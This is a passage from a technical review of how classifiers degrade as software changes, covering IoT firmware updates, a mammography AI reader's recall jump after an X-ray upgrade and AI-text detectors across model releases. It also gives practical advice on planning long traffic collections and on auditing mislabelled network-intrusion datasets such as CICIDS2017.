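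Andrews and colleagues took each device's traffic between midnight and 6 a.m. and cut it into 15-minute windows that overlapped by three minutes, which gave up to 30 windows a day. They turned each window into a small greyscale image, with a row for each of 13 protocols and a column for each flow statistic. A twin neural network, made of two identical copies of one network, then compared the images in pairs. Each copy turns an image into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists gives a score near 0 for images from the same device and near 1 for images from different devices. They trained the network on the first two days, so the training data never included two versions of one device.

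Comparing a later day with the first day gives up to 900 scores. The simple rule is to report a change when their average passes 0.5, but across ten training runs this rule detected only 35% of version changes. A bulb on new firmware still resembles its old self far more than it resembles a plug. Andrews and colleagues therefore used Hedges' g, an effect size that divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores:

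g = J · (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s

Here x̄₁ is the average score on the later day, x̄₂ the average in the baseline comparison and s the pooled standard deviation. J = 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) corrects for small samples and is 0.9996 for two sets of 900 scores. They reported a change when g was above 0.5. The table shows three updates from one of the runs.

| Device and versions | Change in the traffic | Average score, baseline → after | Hedges' g |
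|---|---|---|---|
| TP-Link HS110 plug, 1.0.10 → 1.2.6 | New UDP protocol, newer TLS, fewer TCP and TLS bytes | 0.0006 → 0.9960 | 66.8 |
| LIFX A19 bulb, 2.7 → 2.8 | Bulb stops pinging the router | 0.00003 → 0.083 | 0.53 |
| Tapo L530e bulb, 1.2.2 → 1.2.4 | No change in flow statistics | 0.0005 → 0.0010 | 0.08 |

The LIFX update barely passed the threshold. The Tapo update did not change the flow statistics, and none of the ten trained networks detected it. The bulb exchanged the same number of packets, of the same sizes, before and after the update. Only the server's hostname and the source port, which is random anyway, differed. A classifier that used domain names might have detected the change, unless it kept only the last two parts of each name, as the classifiers in the 27-week study did, and those parts stayed the same.

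The HS110's very large g may not be due to firmware alone. In the published captures, the plug's local address starts with 192.168.4 before the update and 192.168.49 after it, which suggests that the laboratory network had also changed. Much of the new UDP traffic went to other addresses on that network. Andrews and colleagues point out that a device may reboot during an update and announce itself again to other devices on the network, so a change in traffic after an update need not come from the new code.

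The headline accuracy is 95.83% on days with a stable version and 84.38% on days after a version change, but both figures come from the best of ten training runs. The averages over all ten, 91.67% and 71.25%, are better estimates of what a newly trained network would achieve. The 84.38% is also based on few cases. It equals 27 out of 32, which fits eight devices on four days each, and four days of one device on the same new version are hardly independent tests.

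The false alarm rate would matter more to an operator. At 91.67% accuracy on stable days, a house with 12 devices would get about one false update report a day. *Fine-Grained IoT Device Fingerprinting from Passive Network Traffic to Improve Network Security* (Andrews, 2025) reports that devices received an update every three months on average, so the house would get roughly eight false reports per real update. Some devices vary a great deal without any update. One set of Nanoleaf light panels reached a g of 1.67 on a day when its firmware had not changed, three times the value for the LIFX bulb's real update.

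Updates are hard to detect, which is mostly good for device identification. Andrews and colleagues expect a device's traffic to stay closer to its own earlier traffic than to any other device's, so a classifier will usually still identify it correctly. The HP printer is the counterexample, and nobody has measured how common such cases are. The public data sets lack version records, so a researcher who finds a sudden fall in performance on one of them can't check whether an update coincided with it.

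Unencrypted traffic sometimes shows which version a device is running. In the thesis, Andrews identified 26% of devices and their versions from keywords in unencrypted update traffic. Extending the search to all unencrypted protocols gave 71% accuracy, but only for devices that sent such keywords.

### An unchanged AI reader on upgraded mammography machines

Medical images usually carry the machine's software version in their headers, so researchers can match a classifier's scores to software versions afterwards. The clearest case comes from the breast screening service in Grampian, Scotland, where researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI reader, on 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019 without updating it. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and a score at or above a threshold means the woman should come back for further tests. The share of women called back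 is the recall rate, which is different from the classifier recall described earlier.

At the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The manufacturer then used part of the Grampian data to calculate a threshold for the site, 0.2938. At this new threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% while the X-ray machines ran software version 1.7. After the upgrade to version 1.8, it roughly tripled, to between 23.8% and 38.6%.

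The rate jumped on each of the four upgraded machines on the date it received the new software, and those dates differed. A change in the women attending would not have followed that pattern. The first human reader's monthly rates showed no such jump, ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, so a hospital that monitored only its radiologists would not have detected the change.

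The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after. The table compares the results on the 45,444 examinations left after calibration, which included 303 cancers found at screening.

| Reader | Recall rate | Cancers flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 of 303 | 52.1% |
| Mia, version-specific thresholds | 13.0% | 277 of 303 | 87.6% |
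| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 of 303 | 95.2% |

Most of the fall from 48.3% to 13.0% reflects a preset threshold that was already far too low for these machines before the upgrade. The upgrade accounts for the threefold jump at the site's own threshold.

A new threshold can repair a classifier only if the update shifted the scores but largely preserved their order. If every score rises by a similar amount, a higher threshold flags much the same women as before. If the update makes the scores of healthy women and women with cancer overlap more, no threshold will restore the earlier accuracy, and the classifier needs retraining.

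Version-specific thresholds also need labelled cases from the new version. The Grampian data had so few cancers after the upgrade that the researchers had to add 35 more from one machine to make the threshold calculation more stable. At about 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 35 takes about 4,300 examinations. In live use, the clinic would have had to accept the high recall rate or switch Mia off while it collected these cases.

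It is still unclear which upgrade was installed. The Grampian researchers reported versions 1.7 and 1.8, taken from the image headers. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, attribute the same jump to version 1.10.0.412. The two labels may refer to different components or different numbering schemes. The release notes for 1.10.0.412 list a higher X-ray dose for small breasts and an optional change to the way the breast edge appears, either of which might explain the jump. Those explanations would not apply if the upgrade was a different one.

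### An imaging upgrade that helped two models out of three

A software update can also improve a cancer classifier's performance. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied shear wave elastography, an ultrasound method that estimates how stiff a lump is from the speed of a wave passing through it. They trained models on 1,288 patients measured with the original software, then tested the models on 385 other patients whom a physician had measured with both the original and the updated software. This means differences between patients can't explain a change in the score.

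Their score is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen malignant lump above a randomly chosen benign one.

| Model | Original software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (regression with bent lines) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Cai and colleagues set aside a fourth model, a support vector machine, because its predicted probabilities did not match observed cancer rates. The fall for MARS is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), while the two gains are clearly significant (p < 0.001).

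The update widened the range of wave speeds the software could report, which makes stiff lumps easier to tell from soft ones. The average first reading rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second in the same patients. A model that treats higher speed as a sign of cancer works better when malignant lumps give higher readings. Cai and colleagues suggest that the simple structure of logistic regression helps it carry over to new data, but they did not test why MARS did worse.

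The gains may also partly reflect a mismatch between the two groups of patients that the update happened to reduce. The training patients had an average reading of 4.02, and the updated readings were slightly closer to the training data than the original ones were.

These results do not contradict those from Grampian. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raised every score by 0.2, AUROC would stay the same, but many more women would be recalled at a fixed threshold. A hospital that read only Cai's AUROC figures could expect an improvement and still see a sharp rise in recalls.

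### New versions of a text generator

Detectors of AI-written text face the same problem, since the software that produces their inputs changes with every release. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tests detectors on 4,000 scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector frozen at GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites from any version from GPT-5 onward, whereas one frozen at Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those from the much later Qwen3.8. Detection failed at a few releases rather than declining steadily with age, and it failed most where word frequencies differed most between the old and new versions (a rank correlation of −0.85 across pairs of versions). A commercial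 detector missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of rewrites depending on the version, with no significant link to release date. *AI-GenBench* similarly trains image detectors on older generators and tests them on newer ones.

### Which updates do harm

Whether an update is harmful depends as much on the classifier as on the update. The Tapo bulb's new firmware could not affect a classifier built on flow statistics. A change in a feature that the classifier uses may still be harmless if other features distinguish the device from similar ones, as they did for the Hue bulb. The change is serious when the new values resemble another class, as the printer's resembled a Belkin switch's, or when they push scores across a fixed threshold. An update can also make the classes easier to separate, in which case an old classifier may improve.

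Release notes are a poor guide to which of these will happen. Mackenzie and colleagues found that manufacturers' notes are not always comprehensive and that some updates to mammography machines probably do not change the images. The size of the version step doesn't help much either. An update from 1.7 to 1.8 tripled a recall rate, and one from 2.7 to 2.8 stopped a bulb pinging its router.

The score can also fall without an update. Sivanathan's consistency score for a Triby speaker dropped briefly because a remote server was refusing the speaker's connections. On the score alone, that outage looks like the first hours of the Dropcam upgrade. If a version log had no entry for the speaker that day, the investigator would have reason to suspect the server.

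Software versions also overlap in time, so an overall score can hide the effect of an update. In one English medical physics department, Mackenzie and colleagues found between two and six software versions in use at once on Hologic machines between 2011 and 2024. Suppose that two-thirds of a clinic's examinations come from machines on the old software, where the recall rate is 10%, and one-third from upgraded machines, where it is 30%. The clinic's overall rate is about 17%. To separate the two rates and set a threshold for each version, the clinic needs to know which version each machine ran.

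The version number may not be enough to identify how a machine processes images. The audit includes two Siemens machines of the same model, both running software version VB41A, with different image-processing settings, one of them set up specially for its screening unit. On the Hologic machines, each group of software versions had between one and five different combinations of processing settings. A useful log therefore also records the settings and the date of each change. The old data are worth keeping because, as Mackenzie and colleagues warn, a clinic sometimes cannot reverse an update. The earlier recordings are then the only way to measure what the update did.

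## Planning and running a collection that lasts months or years

Nobody can record the traffic a device sent last year. If a team discovers in month six that it never noted firmware versions, or that it kept traffic summaries instead of the packets it needed, it has to work with the data it has or start again. A week's recording is easy to repeat, so mistakes in it matter much less.

Long-term collection is easier for malware researchers, because old apps survive in archives. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled twelve years of Android apps from AndroZoo, an archive that stores apps along with their dates and antivirus results. But AndroZoo had no valid entries for 2015, and it had too little malware from 2017 and from 2023 to 2025 to reach the dataset's target of 50,000 malicious apps a year.

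### Six collections compared

The Kolcun, Maali and Azizi collections in the table supplied most of the evidence on falling accuracy. Azizi's two-year recording comes from a study with KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company. Two more traffic collections are public. *Backend-Service Fingerprints* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, used records of 60 device types from an internet provider's laboratory. *CESNET-TLS-Year22* (Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2024) contains encrypted web traffic recorded on the live Czech research network, which serves about half a million users.

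| Collection | Span | Classes | Sites | Source of labels | Versions logged | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolcun and colleagues | 27 weeks, continuous | 41 devices | One laboratory | Hardware address | No | Extracted features only |
| Maali and colleagues | 21-day blocks, December 2022 to April 2024 | 90 devices | Laboratories in the UK and the US | Known devices | No | No release stated |
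| KDDI data (Azizi and colleagues) | October 2021 to December 2023 | 21 makes and models | One laboratory | Known devices | None described | No release described |
| 60-type data (Azizi and colleagues) | Mid-2019 to end of 2020, and all of 2022 | 18 and 52 makes and models, 60 in all | One laboratory | Known devices | None described | Yes, as service traces |
| CESNET-TLS-Year22 (Hynek and colleagues) | All of 2022 | 180 web services | One live network, five probes | Server name in each connection | Capture software only | Yes |
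| LAMDA (Haque and colleagues) | 2013 to 2025, without 2015 | Malware or benign, with 1,380 malware families | One app archive | Antivirus results | Each app has a unique file hash | Yes |

The main trade-off is between certain labels and realistic use. In a test bed, the labels are certain because the researchers connected every device themselves, but hardly anyone there uses the devices as a household would.

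Traffic from a live network reflects real use, but researchers never see what produced it. Hynek and colleagues labelled each flow by the server name that an app or browser sends when it opens an encrypted connection. They compiled a list matching names to services from the services' documentation, a lookup tool and names they selected themselves from those on the network. Such a list can go out of date during a long collection. If a service moves some of its traffic to a domain that is not on the list, those flows drop out of the data, and the service seems to have changed less than it did. Software that encrypts the server name would remove the label.

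Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, point out that nobody can guarantee the quality of automatic labels, and that quality tends to suffer as data sets grow. Haque and colleagues dealt with this by discarding apps that one to three antivirus products flagged. They labelled apps with no flags benign and apps with at least four malicious. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the discarded apps are probably also harder for a classifier, so a test without them may be too easy.

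One compromise is to put known devices in real homes, as in the 47-day study of 12 households. The labels are then as certain as in a laboratory, and the data reflect real use. This requires a set of devices for every home and the households' cooperation throughout the collection.

### State the claim

The first step is to write down what the data should be able to show. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, advises researchers to match the design to the decision at stake, name the population a result applies to, and report when the result would not hold. As an example of what goes wrong otherwise, Le describes studies that disagree about the best method for detecting network intrusions. One ranks random forests first, another deep feed-forward networks and a third recurrent networks. Le attributes the disagreement to differences in how the studies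 tested the methods.

For device identification, a usable claim might be that a random forest trained on three months of traffic from 30 named models, and not retrained, keeps a macro F1 of at least 0.90 for the next 12 months in the same laboratory. Testing it takes 15 months of traffic from those 30 models at one site, and a macro F1 below 0.90 during the last 12 months would refute it. If the claim is about other people's homes, the collection also needs several homes that contributed nothing to the training data. If it is about surviving firmware updates, the recording has to be long enough to include some.

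### Choose the classes and sites

Researchers usually choose devices by popularity. Kolcun and colleagues, for example, bought the most popular ones in each category from a large online retailer. The resulting set resembles what people own, but it may leave out the hardest comparisons. In the 60-type data, most errors were confusions between devices from the same manufacturer, so a test set with one plug, one bulb and one camera from different makers would be unrealistically easy. A collection should include several similar models from at least one or two makers.

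The balance between device categories affects what macro F1 measures. Eight of the 21 device types in the KDDI data are voice assistants, while plugs, bulbs and power strips have one type each, so macro F1 on these data mostly reflects how well the classifier handles speakers and other devices that send a lot of traffic.

Homes also contain phones and laptops. Kolcun and colleagues left these out of training, but saved the traffic of the phones that controlled their devices in separate files. This takes little effort and lets researchers later test a classifier on devices it wasn't trained on.

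Device counts need care too. Maali and colleagues' 90 devices cover only 77 different models, because 13 models were in both laboratories. The list also includes phones, tablets and network storage.

The 13 shared models are the most useful part of the two-site design, because if each laboratory had different devices, nobody could tell whether a difference in traffic came from the place or the device. Over the same 21 idle days, Maali and colleagues counted 56 domain names in the US laboratory and 35 in the UK. A Google Home Mini contacted time servers 97 times a day in the US and 37 times in the UK. A second site needs the same models and dates as the first.

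### Choose the length

A test of whether a classifier survives updates has to contain updates. Suppose, for illustration, that a device receives an update every 120 days on average, at random times. The probability that a recording of T days contains at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−T/120)

For a seven-day capture this is 1 − exp(−7/120), or about 6%. For 27 weeks it is 79%, and for two years over 99%.

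A measured figure should replace the 120 days where one exists. Breitenbacher, Homoliak and colleagues (2019) looked up the firmware release dates of 15 products from ASUS, D-Link and TP-Link for *HADES-IoT*, a paper on protecting devices from malware. The average time between releases was 5.54 months, or about 169 days, and ranged from 1.13 months for a TP-Link Deco M5 to 15.03 months for an ASUS RT-N10E. The table applies the formula to these intervals.

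| Recording length | Update every 34 days (fastest product) | Every 120 days (illustrative) | Every 169 days (average product) | Every 458 days (slowest product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 19% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 21 days | 46% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 27 weeks | Over 99% | 79% | 67% | 34% |
| 1 year | Over 99% | 95% | 88% | 55% |
| 2 years | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% | 80% |

Applying the formula to each of the 15 products separately gives an expected count of about 11 products with a new release during a 27-week recording and about one during a seven-day recording.

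These are release dates, and many owners install releases late or never. Makers can also be slow to release fixes. Bradley and Barrera, in *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices*, cite a study in which one vendor took nearly 1,500 days to fix a critical flaw in a standard encryption library. By contrast, Andrews's laboratory devices received an update every three months on average. The 15 products are mostly routers and cameras, so they may be a poor guide to bulbs or speakers. A planner can get a better guide by looking up the release history of each model on the shopping list.

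The assumption of random timing matters as well. If updates came exactly every 120 days, a 27-week recording would be certain to contain one.

A recording also needs enough data from before and after an update to compare the two. If a team wants at least 21 days on each side, the update must fall within the middle 147 days of a 27-week (189-day) recording. The probability of that is 71%, compared with 79% for an update at any point in the recording.

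These figures are for one device. With 41 devices and the same 120-day update interval, a seven-day capture has a 91% chance of containing at least one update, but about 39 of the devices will not be updated during the capture.

Seasonal changes are another reason to record for longer. Hynek and colleagues recorded less traffic at weekends, on public holidays and when universities were closed. A one-year recording contains each season only once, which is not enough to tell a seasonal change from a lasting one.

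### Continuous recording or repeated blocks

Kolcun and colleagues recorded continuously. Maali and colleagues recorded for a total of 105 days spread over a year, in five 21-day blocks in December 2022 and January, March, June and December 2023.

Three weeks is long enough to catch most of a device's ordinary behaviour. In the 60-type data, one I-O DATA camera looked up domain names on only 11% of the days it was active. If those days fall at random, a seven-day recording misses the lookups 44% of the time and a 21-day recording misses them 9% of the time. Azizi and colleagues also found that, for most devices, the mix of network services used settled into a stable pattern within 16 days.

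A single block still misses patterns that appear only some of the time. The same method extracted 120 distinct patterns of use in seven months of traffic from 18 device types, an average of nearly seven per type.

Collecting data in blocks loses information about what happens in the gaps. An update during a gap affects the next block, but the team cannot date it, as with the forest's collapse in the year-long test. Several updates in one gap can also look like a single change. With a gap of ten weeks and an update every 120 days on average, a device has a 44% chance of at least one update in the gap and a 12% chance of two or more. A change may even begin and end within a gap. Blocks in January and September 2023 would have missed the whole period in which the forest failed to recognise the JVCKENWOOD hub.

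Continuous recording avoids these problems, but it ties up equipment and staff at one site, so a team with a fixed budget may have to give up a second site. It also doesn't guarantee variety, because months of recording in a quiet laboratory capture mostly idle traffic.

A good compromise is to collect flow records continuously and full packets only in blocks. Flow records are small. The 3.38 million flows in the KDDI data for the two years after training would fit in about 0.6 gigabytes, at 22 features of eight bytes each. The flow records show when something changed, and the nearest packet block helps identify the change.

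### Capture the traffic

The simplest arrangement for a test bed is a computer that acts as the home router. Kolcun and colleagues used a Linux server with Wi-Fi and wired connections. When a new device joined, the software gave it a local address and began recording its packets in a separate file. Maali and colleagues also kept each device's local address fixed, which makes later mislabelling less likely.

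The flow exporter, the program that turns packets into flow records, should keep the same settings throughout the collection. Kolcun and colleagues closed a record after 30 seconds of continuous traffic, and Hynek and colleagues after five minutes. A camera that streams for 20 minutes therefore produces 40 records under the first setting and four under the second, with different durations and byte counts. Changing the setting halfway through would look like drift in every device that sends long streams.

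Something similar happened on the Czech network after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A surge of attacks overloaded the links from the monitoring probes, and some data were lost. On 9 March the operators installed a new version of their exporter, which reduced the load partly by skipping retransmitted packets. This changed the recorded packet sequences and caused the year's steepest drop in classifier performance. Hynek and colleagues recommend treating weeks 1–9 and 11–52 as separate data sets, so the longest consistent stretch is 42 weeks instead of 52.

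If an exporter has to change, a team can measure the effect directly by running the old and new versions side by side for a week or two. A team that keeps the raw packets can also reprocess everything with the new version. Keeping them is realistic for a few dozen home devices but not for a backbone, where a single 100-gigabit-per-second line at full capacity carries over a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day.

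Packets discarded by a filter cannot be recovered, so it is safer to record everything and filter a copy. The 60-type data leave out traffic between devices on the local network. This made sense for a study of remote services, but it would have hidden the new local messages that the HS110 plug began to send after its update.

Sampling changes the class shares. Hynek and colleagues kept one flow in 15 from the busiest 5% of services and every flow from the least busy 60%, then kept one in ten of the flows they had selected. The dataset therefore contains one in 150 flows from the busiest services and one in ten from the quietest, which underrepresents the busiest services fifteenfold relative to the quietest. They also adjusted the rates to traffic every five minutes. Haque and colleagues similarly aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, whereas some earlier work used nine benign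 apps for each malicious one. Because precision depends on class shares, a collector who samples should store the sampling rate with each record so that later users can restore the original proportions.

Each year, Haque and colleagues requested 20% more apps than they needed, because some would not download or unpack, and they logged the failures.

### Keep the version log

Without a version log, researchers have to guess why a device's behaviour changed. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Functions*, noticed that an Amazon Echo made far more domain lookups than usual between 10 and 14 August 2019. They suggest that its servers may have shifted temporarily after an update, but had no record to confirm this.

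The log needs one row per observation, including observations that found no change. The rows below are invented.

| Date and time | Unit | Event | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 09:10 | Plug 2 | Weekly check | 1.0.10 | Maker's app |
| 9 March, 14:00 | Flow exporter | Software update | 4.2 → 4.3 | Installation record |
| 10 March, 16:20 | All devices | Power cut, 12 minutes | – | Router's own log |
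| 11 March, 09:05 | Plug 2 | Weekly check | 1.2.6 | Maker's app |

The plug's firmware changed between the two weekly checks. The exporter also changed that week and every device restarted, so any of these three events could explain a fall in the plug's score.

The power cut may also have triggered the update. Bradley and Barrera searched existing recordings from 55 consumer devices for words such as "firmware" and "upgrade" in readable web traffic. Nine devices sent such words, and all nine did so both when they powered on and while idle. If devices tend to look for updates when they restart, outages and updates will often coincide, so the log has to include both.

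Somebody has to open each maker's app to keep the firmware log, because readable traffic gives version numbers for only some devices. This was the case in Andrews's tests, and in Bradley and Barrera's data only seven of the 55 devices revealed a version. Counting how often words such as "firmware" appear in the traffic is not a reliable way to detect updates either. Nearly every request from a WeMo plug mentioned its firmware without any sign of an update, while an Apple TV that downloaded new system software produced a single match. Where version numbers are readable, they are a useful cross-check on the log.

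The longer the interval between firmware checks, the more traffic has an uncertain version. If each device updates every 120 days on average, about 6% of the intervals between weekly checks will contain an update, compared with about 22% of 30-day intervals. At two minutes per check, checking 41 devices takes 82 minutes a week, or about 37 hours over 27 weeks and 142 hours over two years. The same visit can confirm that each device still works.

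The team also needs a rule for updates that require the owner's approval. Kolcun and colleagues installed none, which represents an owner who never opens the app. Installing every update on the day of release represents an unusually careful owner. A team with two units of the same model can update one and leave the other alone, so that it records both versions over the same dates.

### Record outages, activity and lost devices

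A day without traffic can mean that a device was off, that its maker's server was down or that the recording failed. The easiest way to check is to count each device's flows daily. If every count drops to zero, the recording or the network failed, but if only one does, the cause is that device or its server. Hynek and colleagues publish daily counts for each service with their traffic data and report eight days on which the monitoring system had outages. A test bed could also include a cheap small computer that sends one packet a minute, so that a gap in its traffic would show when recording stopped.

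The team should also record events outside the test while it still remembers them. On 7 February 2022 the Czech network reopened a direct link to a partner network after almost two months, which raised the share of Google services in the data. Hynek and colleagues could explain the resulting fall in accuracy because they ran the network, but someone who downloads the data years later could not work it out without a note.

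User activity needs planning, especially in a laboratory. Maali and colleagues recorded idle traffic from both laboratories in December 2022, while the students were away. They recorded active use in the UK laboratory in February 2024, when people entered about 20 times a day and used at least one device each time. The idle and active recordings therefore differ in how much people used the devices, in site, and by 14 months of possible updates. Scheduling idle and active days within every block, at every site, would separate these effects. Logging what people did and when also helps, because "idle" covers several states. For example, an Amazon Echo Show may still be shuffling photos on its screen when nobody is speaking to it.

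Devices also drop out. The provider's laboratory recordings cover 18 device types for 2019–2020 and 52 for 2022, but only 60 in total, so ten types appear in both. The other eight from 2019–2020 may have failed or been unplugged, or they may have missed only part of 2022, because Azizi and colleagues kept only types that were active throughout each period. This rule gives a tidy data set, but it would exclude a device that stopped working after an update or after its maker shut down a server, which an operator would want to know about. Partial records are worth keeping, with the date and cause of each loss.

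The phrase "active throughout" also needs a definition. The 2025 paper counts 13 types as active from mid-2019 to the end of 2020, and the 2026 paper counts 18 for what appears to be the same laboratory and period. A rule such as "at least one flow every week" would make the counts comparable.

Suppose 10% of devices drop out each year. A test bed of 41 would have about 33 left after two years. Buying spares at the start protects against these losses and against models being discontinued. A model can stay in homes long after shops stop selling it. Bradley and Barrera contrast personal computers, which people may replace after five to ten years, with smart thermostats, which may have to run for decades. A spare may differ from the unit it replaces in firmware or circuit board revision, so it should have its own entry in the log.

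New device types also join during a collection, as when the provider's laboratory added 22 in 2020. The team can use these later additions to test how a classifier treats devices it has never seen, provided that they record when each device joined and keep it out of the training data.

### Protect privacy

A live network carries the traffic of people who never volunteered for a study, so Hynek and colleagues processed everything automatically and anonymised it at once. They replaced each user's address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address, and mixed a secret value into the calculation. Without the secret, anyone could hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look up the originals. They also deleted hardware addresses and the users' port numbers, and rounded the start time of each flow down to the hour.

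Each of these steps removes some information. Without hardware addresses, nobody can connect a flow to a particular device or its firmware. Because timestamps are rounded, a flow stamped 10:00 could have come before or after an update installed at 10:40. A team that needs finer timing can keep an unrounded copy under restricted access and publish the rounded one, if its approval allows this.

The ethics committee of the Czech Technical University approved publishing the data without individual consent, and the network's terms of use already allowed the operators to share anonymised data. This approval did not cover *CESNET-TimeSeries24*, a second data set from the same network, which was approved separately under its own reference number.

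A test bed avoids most of the consent problems of a home study, but not all. Kolcun and colleagues' cameras and speakers stood in a laboratory where people worked during the day, and some of the devices may have reacted to them. Anyone who shares a room with recording devices, including guests in a home study, should know about them before recording begins. Consent is hard to obtain two years later, when some of those people may have moved away.

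## Checking the data and the code

A fault in the data can raise a classifier's score as easily as lower it, so a high score is not evidence that the data are sound. Suppose a recording program cuts the last two packets off every conversation of a smart plug but leaves other devices' conversations whole. A random forest will recognise the plug by the missing packets and score well in the laboratory, but it will fail to recognise the plug on a router that records whole conversations.

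The best-studied example is CICIDS2017, a public dataset for training programs that detect network attacks. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over five days in July 2017, on a test network where software imitated users and attack tools targeted them. It holds 2.8 million flows, each labelled as benign or as one of 14 kinds of attack. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 38 papers that used this dataset or one of six similar ones. Almost all relied on mislabelled or unclear data, and very few showed any sign that the researchers had looked at the packets.

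### Wrong labels

In CICIDS2017, any flow between an attacker's machine and a victim's during an attack is labelled as that attack, whatever the flow contains. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) re-examined the original packets in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* and found that the published attack times were imprecise and that many flows labelled as attacks contained no attack. Guessing passwords on a website requires sending data, yet most flows labelled as this attack carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet class, where infected machines report to a controlling server, the server had refused two out of three connections.

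Engelen and colleagues gave such flows the separate label "attempted", which cut the password class from 1,365 flows to 151 and the botnet class from 2,208 to 738. A program that examines one flow at a time cannot tell a refused botnet connection from any other refused connection, so the separate label suits it. Someone investigating an infected machine would want the refused connections as well, and labelling the flows instead of deleting them lets each user decide whether to include them.

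Labelling traffic by hardware address in a device test bed can give two devices the same label. For example, a Philips Hue switch has no internet connection of its own, so it sends radio messages to the Hue Bridge, which forwards them under the bridge's address. Kostas and Kostas call this the transfer problem. The simplest remedy is to define the class as the bridge and everything connected through it, and to document this definition.

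Flood and colleagues found a way to check a class's labels from a small sample, since nobody can read millions of flows. They grouped flows that had the same destination port and similar byte counts in each direction. They then picked one flow from each group, found it in the packet recording, and checked whether its content matched its label. The same method would work for a smart plug, whose traffic probably falls into few groups.

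They also tested labels automatically, using a program that found the four flows most similar to each flow and flagged the flow if most of those four had a different label. It flagged 81% of the small "infiltration" class in CICIDS2017 and none of the largest attack class. A flagged label needs checking but may be correct, since two plugs from the same maker may produce similar flows that are correctly given different labels.

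### Duplicates and gaps

Duplicate packets usually come from the recording equipment. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, compared each packet in CICIDS2017 with the 10,000 before it and removed the copies, which made up between 3.6% and 6.1% of each day's packets. They then sorted the rest by time, since up to 0.09% were out of order. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, also found duplicate and out-of-order packets. Duplicates change a flow's features. For example, if the recorder copies one of a plug's nine outgoing packets, the recorded flow has ten, and one of the gaps between them is close to zero.

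Whole files can be duplicates too. The successor to CICIDS2017, recorded in 2018, has a file of the previous day's traffic in its folder for Friday 2 March. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *CNS2022 Code*, tell users to delete it before doing anything else. In a test that spans months, such a copy would put old traffic into a later period and make a frozen classifier look more stable than it is. Comparing the timestamps inside each file with the date on its folder would reveal the error.

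Repeated flows can also be genuine, so deleting them would distort the share of flows in each class. It is better to keep them and report two scores, one on all test flows and one on only those with no exact copy in the training set.

A researcher can find gaps in a dataset by comparing its documentation with its files. Kostas, Just and Lones (2023), in *Externally validating the IoTDevID device identification methodology*, did this for CIC-IoT-22, a public collection of device traffic. The paper behind the collection describes 60 devices and 30 days of active use, but the idle and active recordings cover 40 devices and include only 24 of the active days. Some devices are also missing on some days, so Kostas and colleagues gave each day a code with one digit per device class, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and compared only days with the same code.

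Counting packets per device per day also reveals days with abnormally heavy traffic. On 26 November 2021, a smart board in CIC-IoT-22 produced twice as much traffic as on the other 53 days combined, and 78.6% of it was empty acknowledgement packets. That day was in the test data, and the classifier labelled most of the board's packets as coming from an Amazon Echo Spot speaker. F1 was 0.11 for the board and 0.56 for the Echo Spot. If both had scored 1, the average F1 over the 31 classes would have been about 0.97 instead of 0.925.

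Network faults can increase TCP retransmissions, which are packets sent again because the first copy seemed lost. Flood and colleagues found that more than 15% of TCP packets in CICIDS2017 were retransmissions. In ordinary traffic, the rate rarely exceeds 3%. If the rate jumps halfway through a long collection, the cause is probably the network or the recorder rather than the devices.

### Errors in the extraction tool

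The program that turns packets into flows can damage every record it writes. A TCP connection ends when both sides have sent a packet with a FIN flag, but CICFlowMeter, which the CICIDS2017 team developed and used to build the dataset, closed the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, mostly one acknowledgement and the second FIN, became a new flow with the same label. Engelen and colleagues found that these leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset and as much as half of several attack classes.

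To repair the data, they first joined the leftovers to their connections and then applied the "attempted" label. After each step they trained a random forest on 75% of the flows and tested it on the rest. In total, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic.

| Class | Flows: original | Flows: joined | Flows: relabelled | F1: original | F1: joined | F1: relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
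| Benign | 2,271,326 | 1,823,964 | 1,823,964 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hulk (server overload) | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
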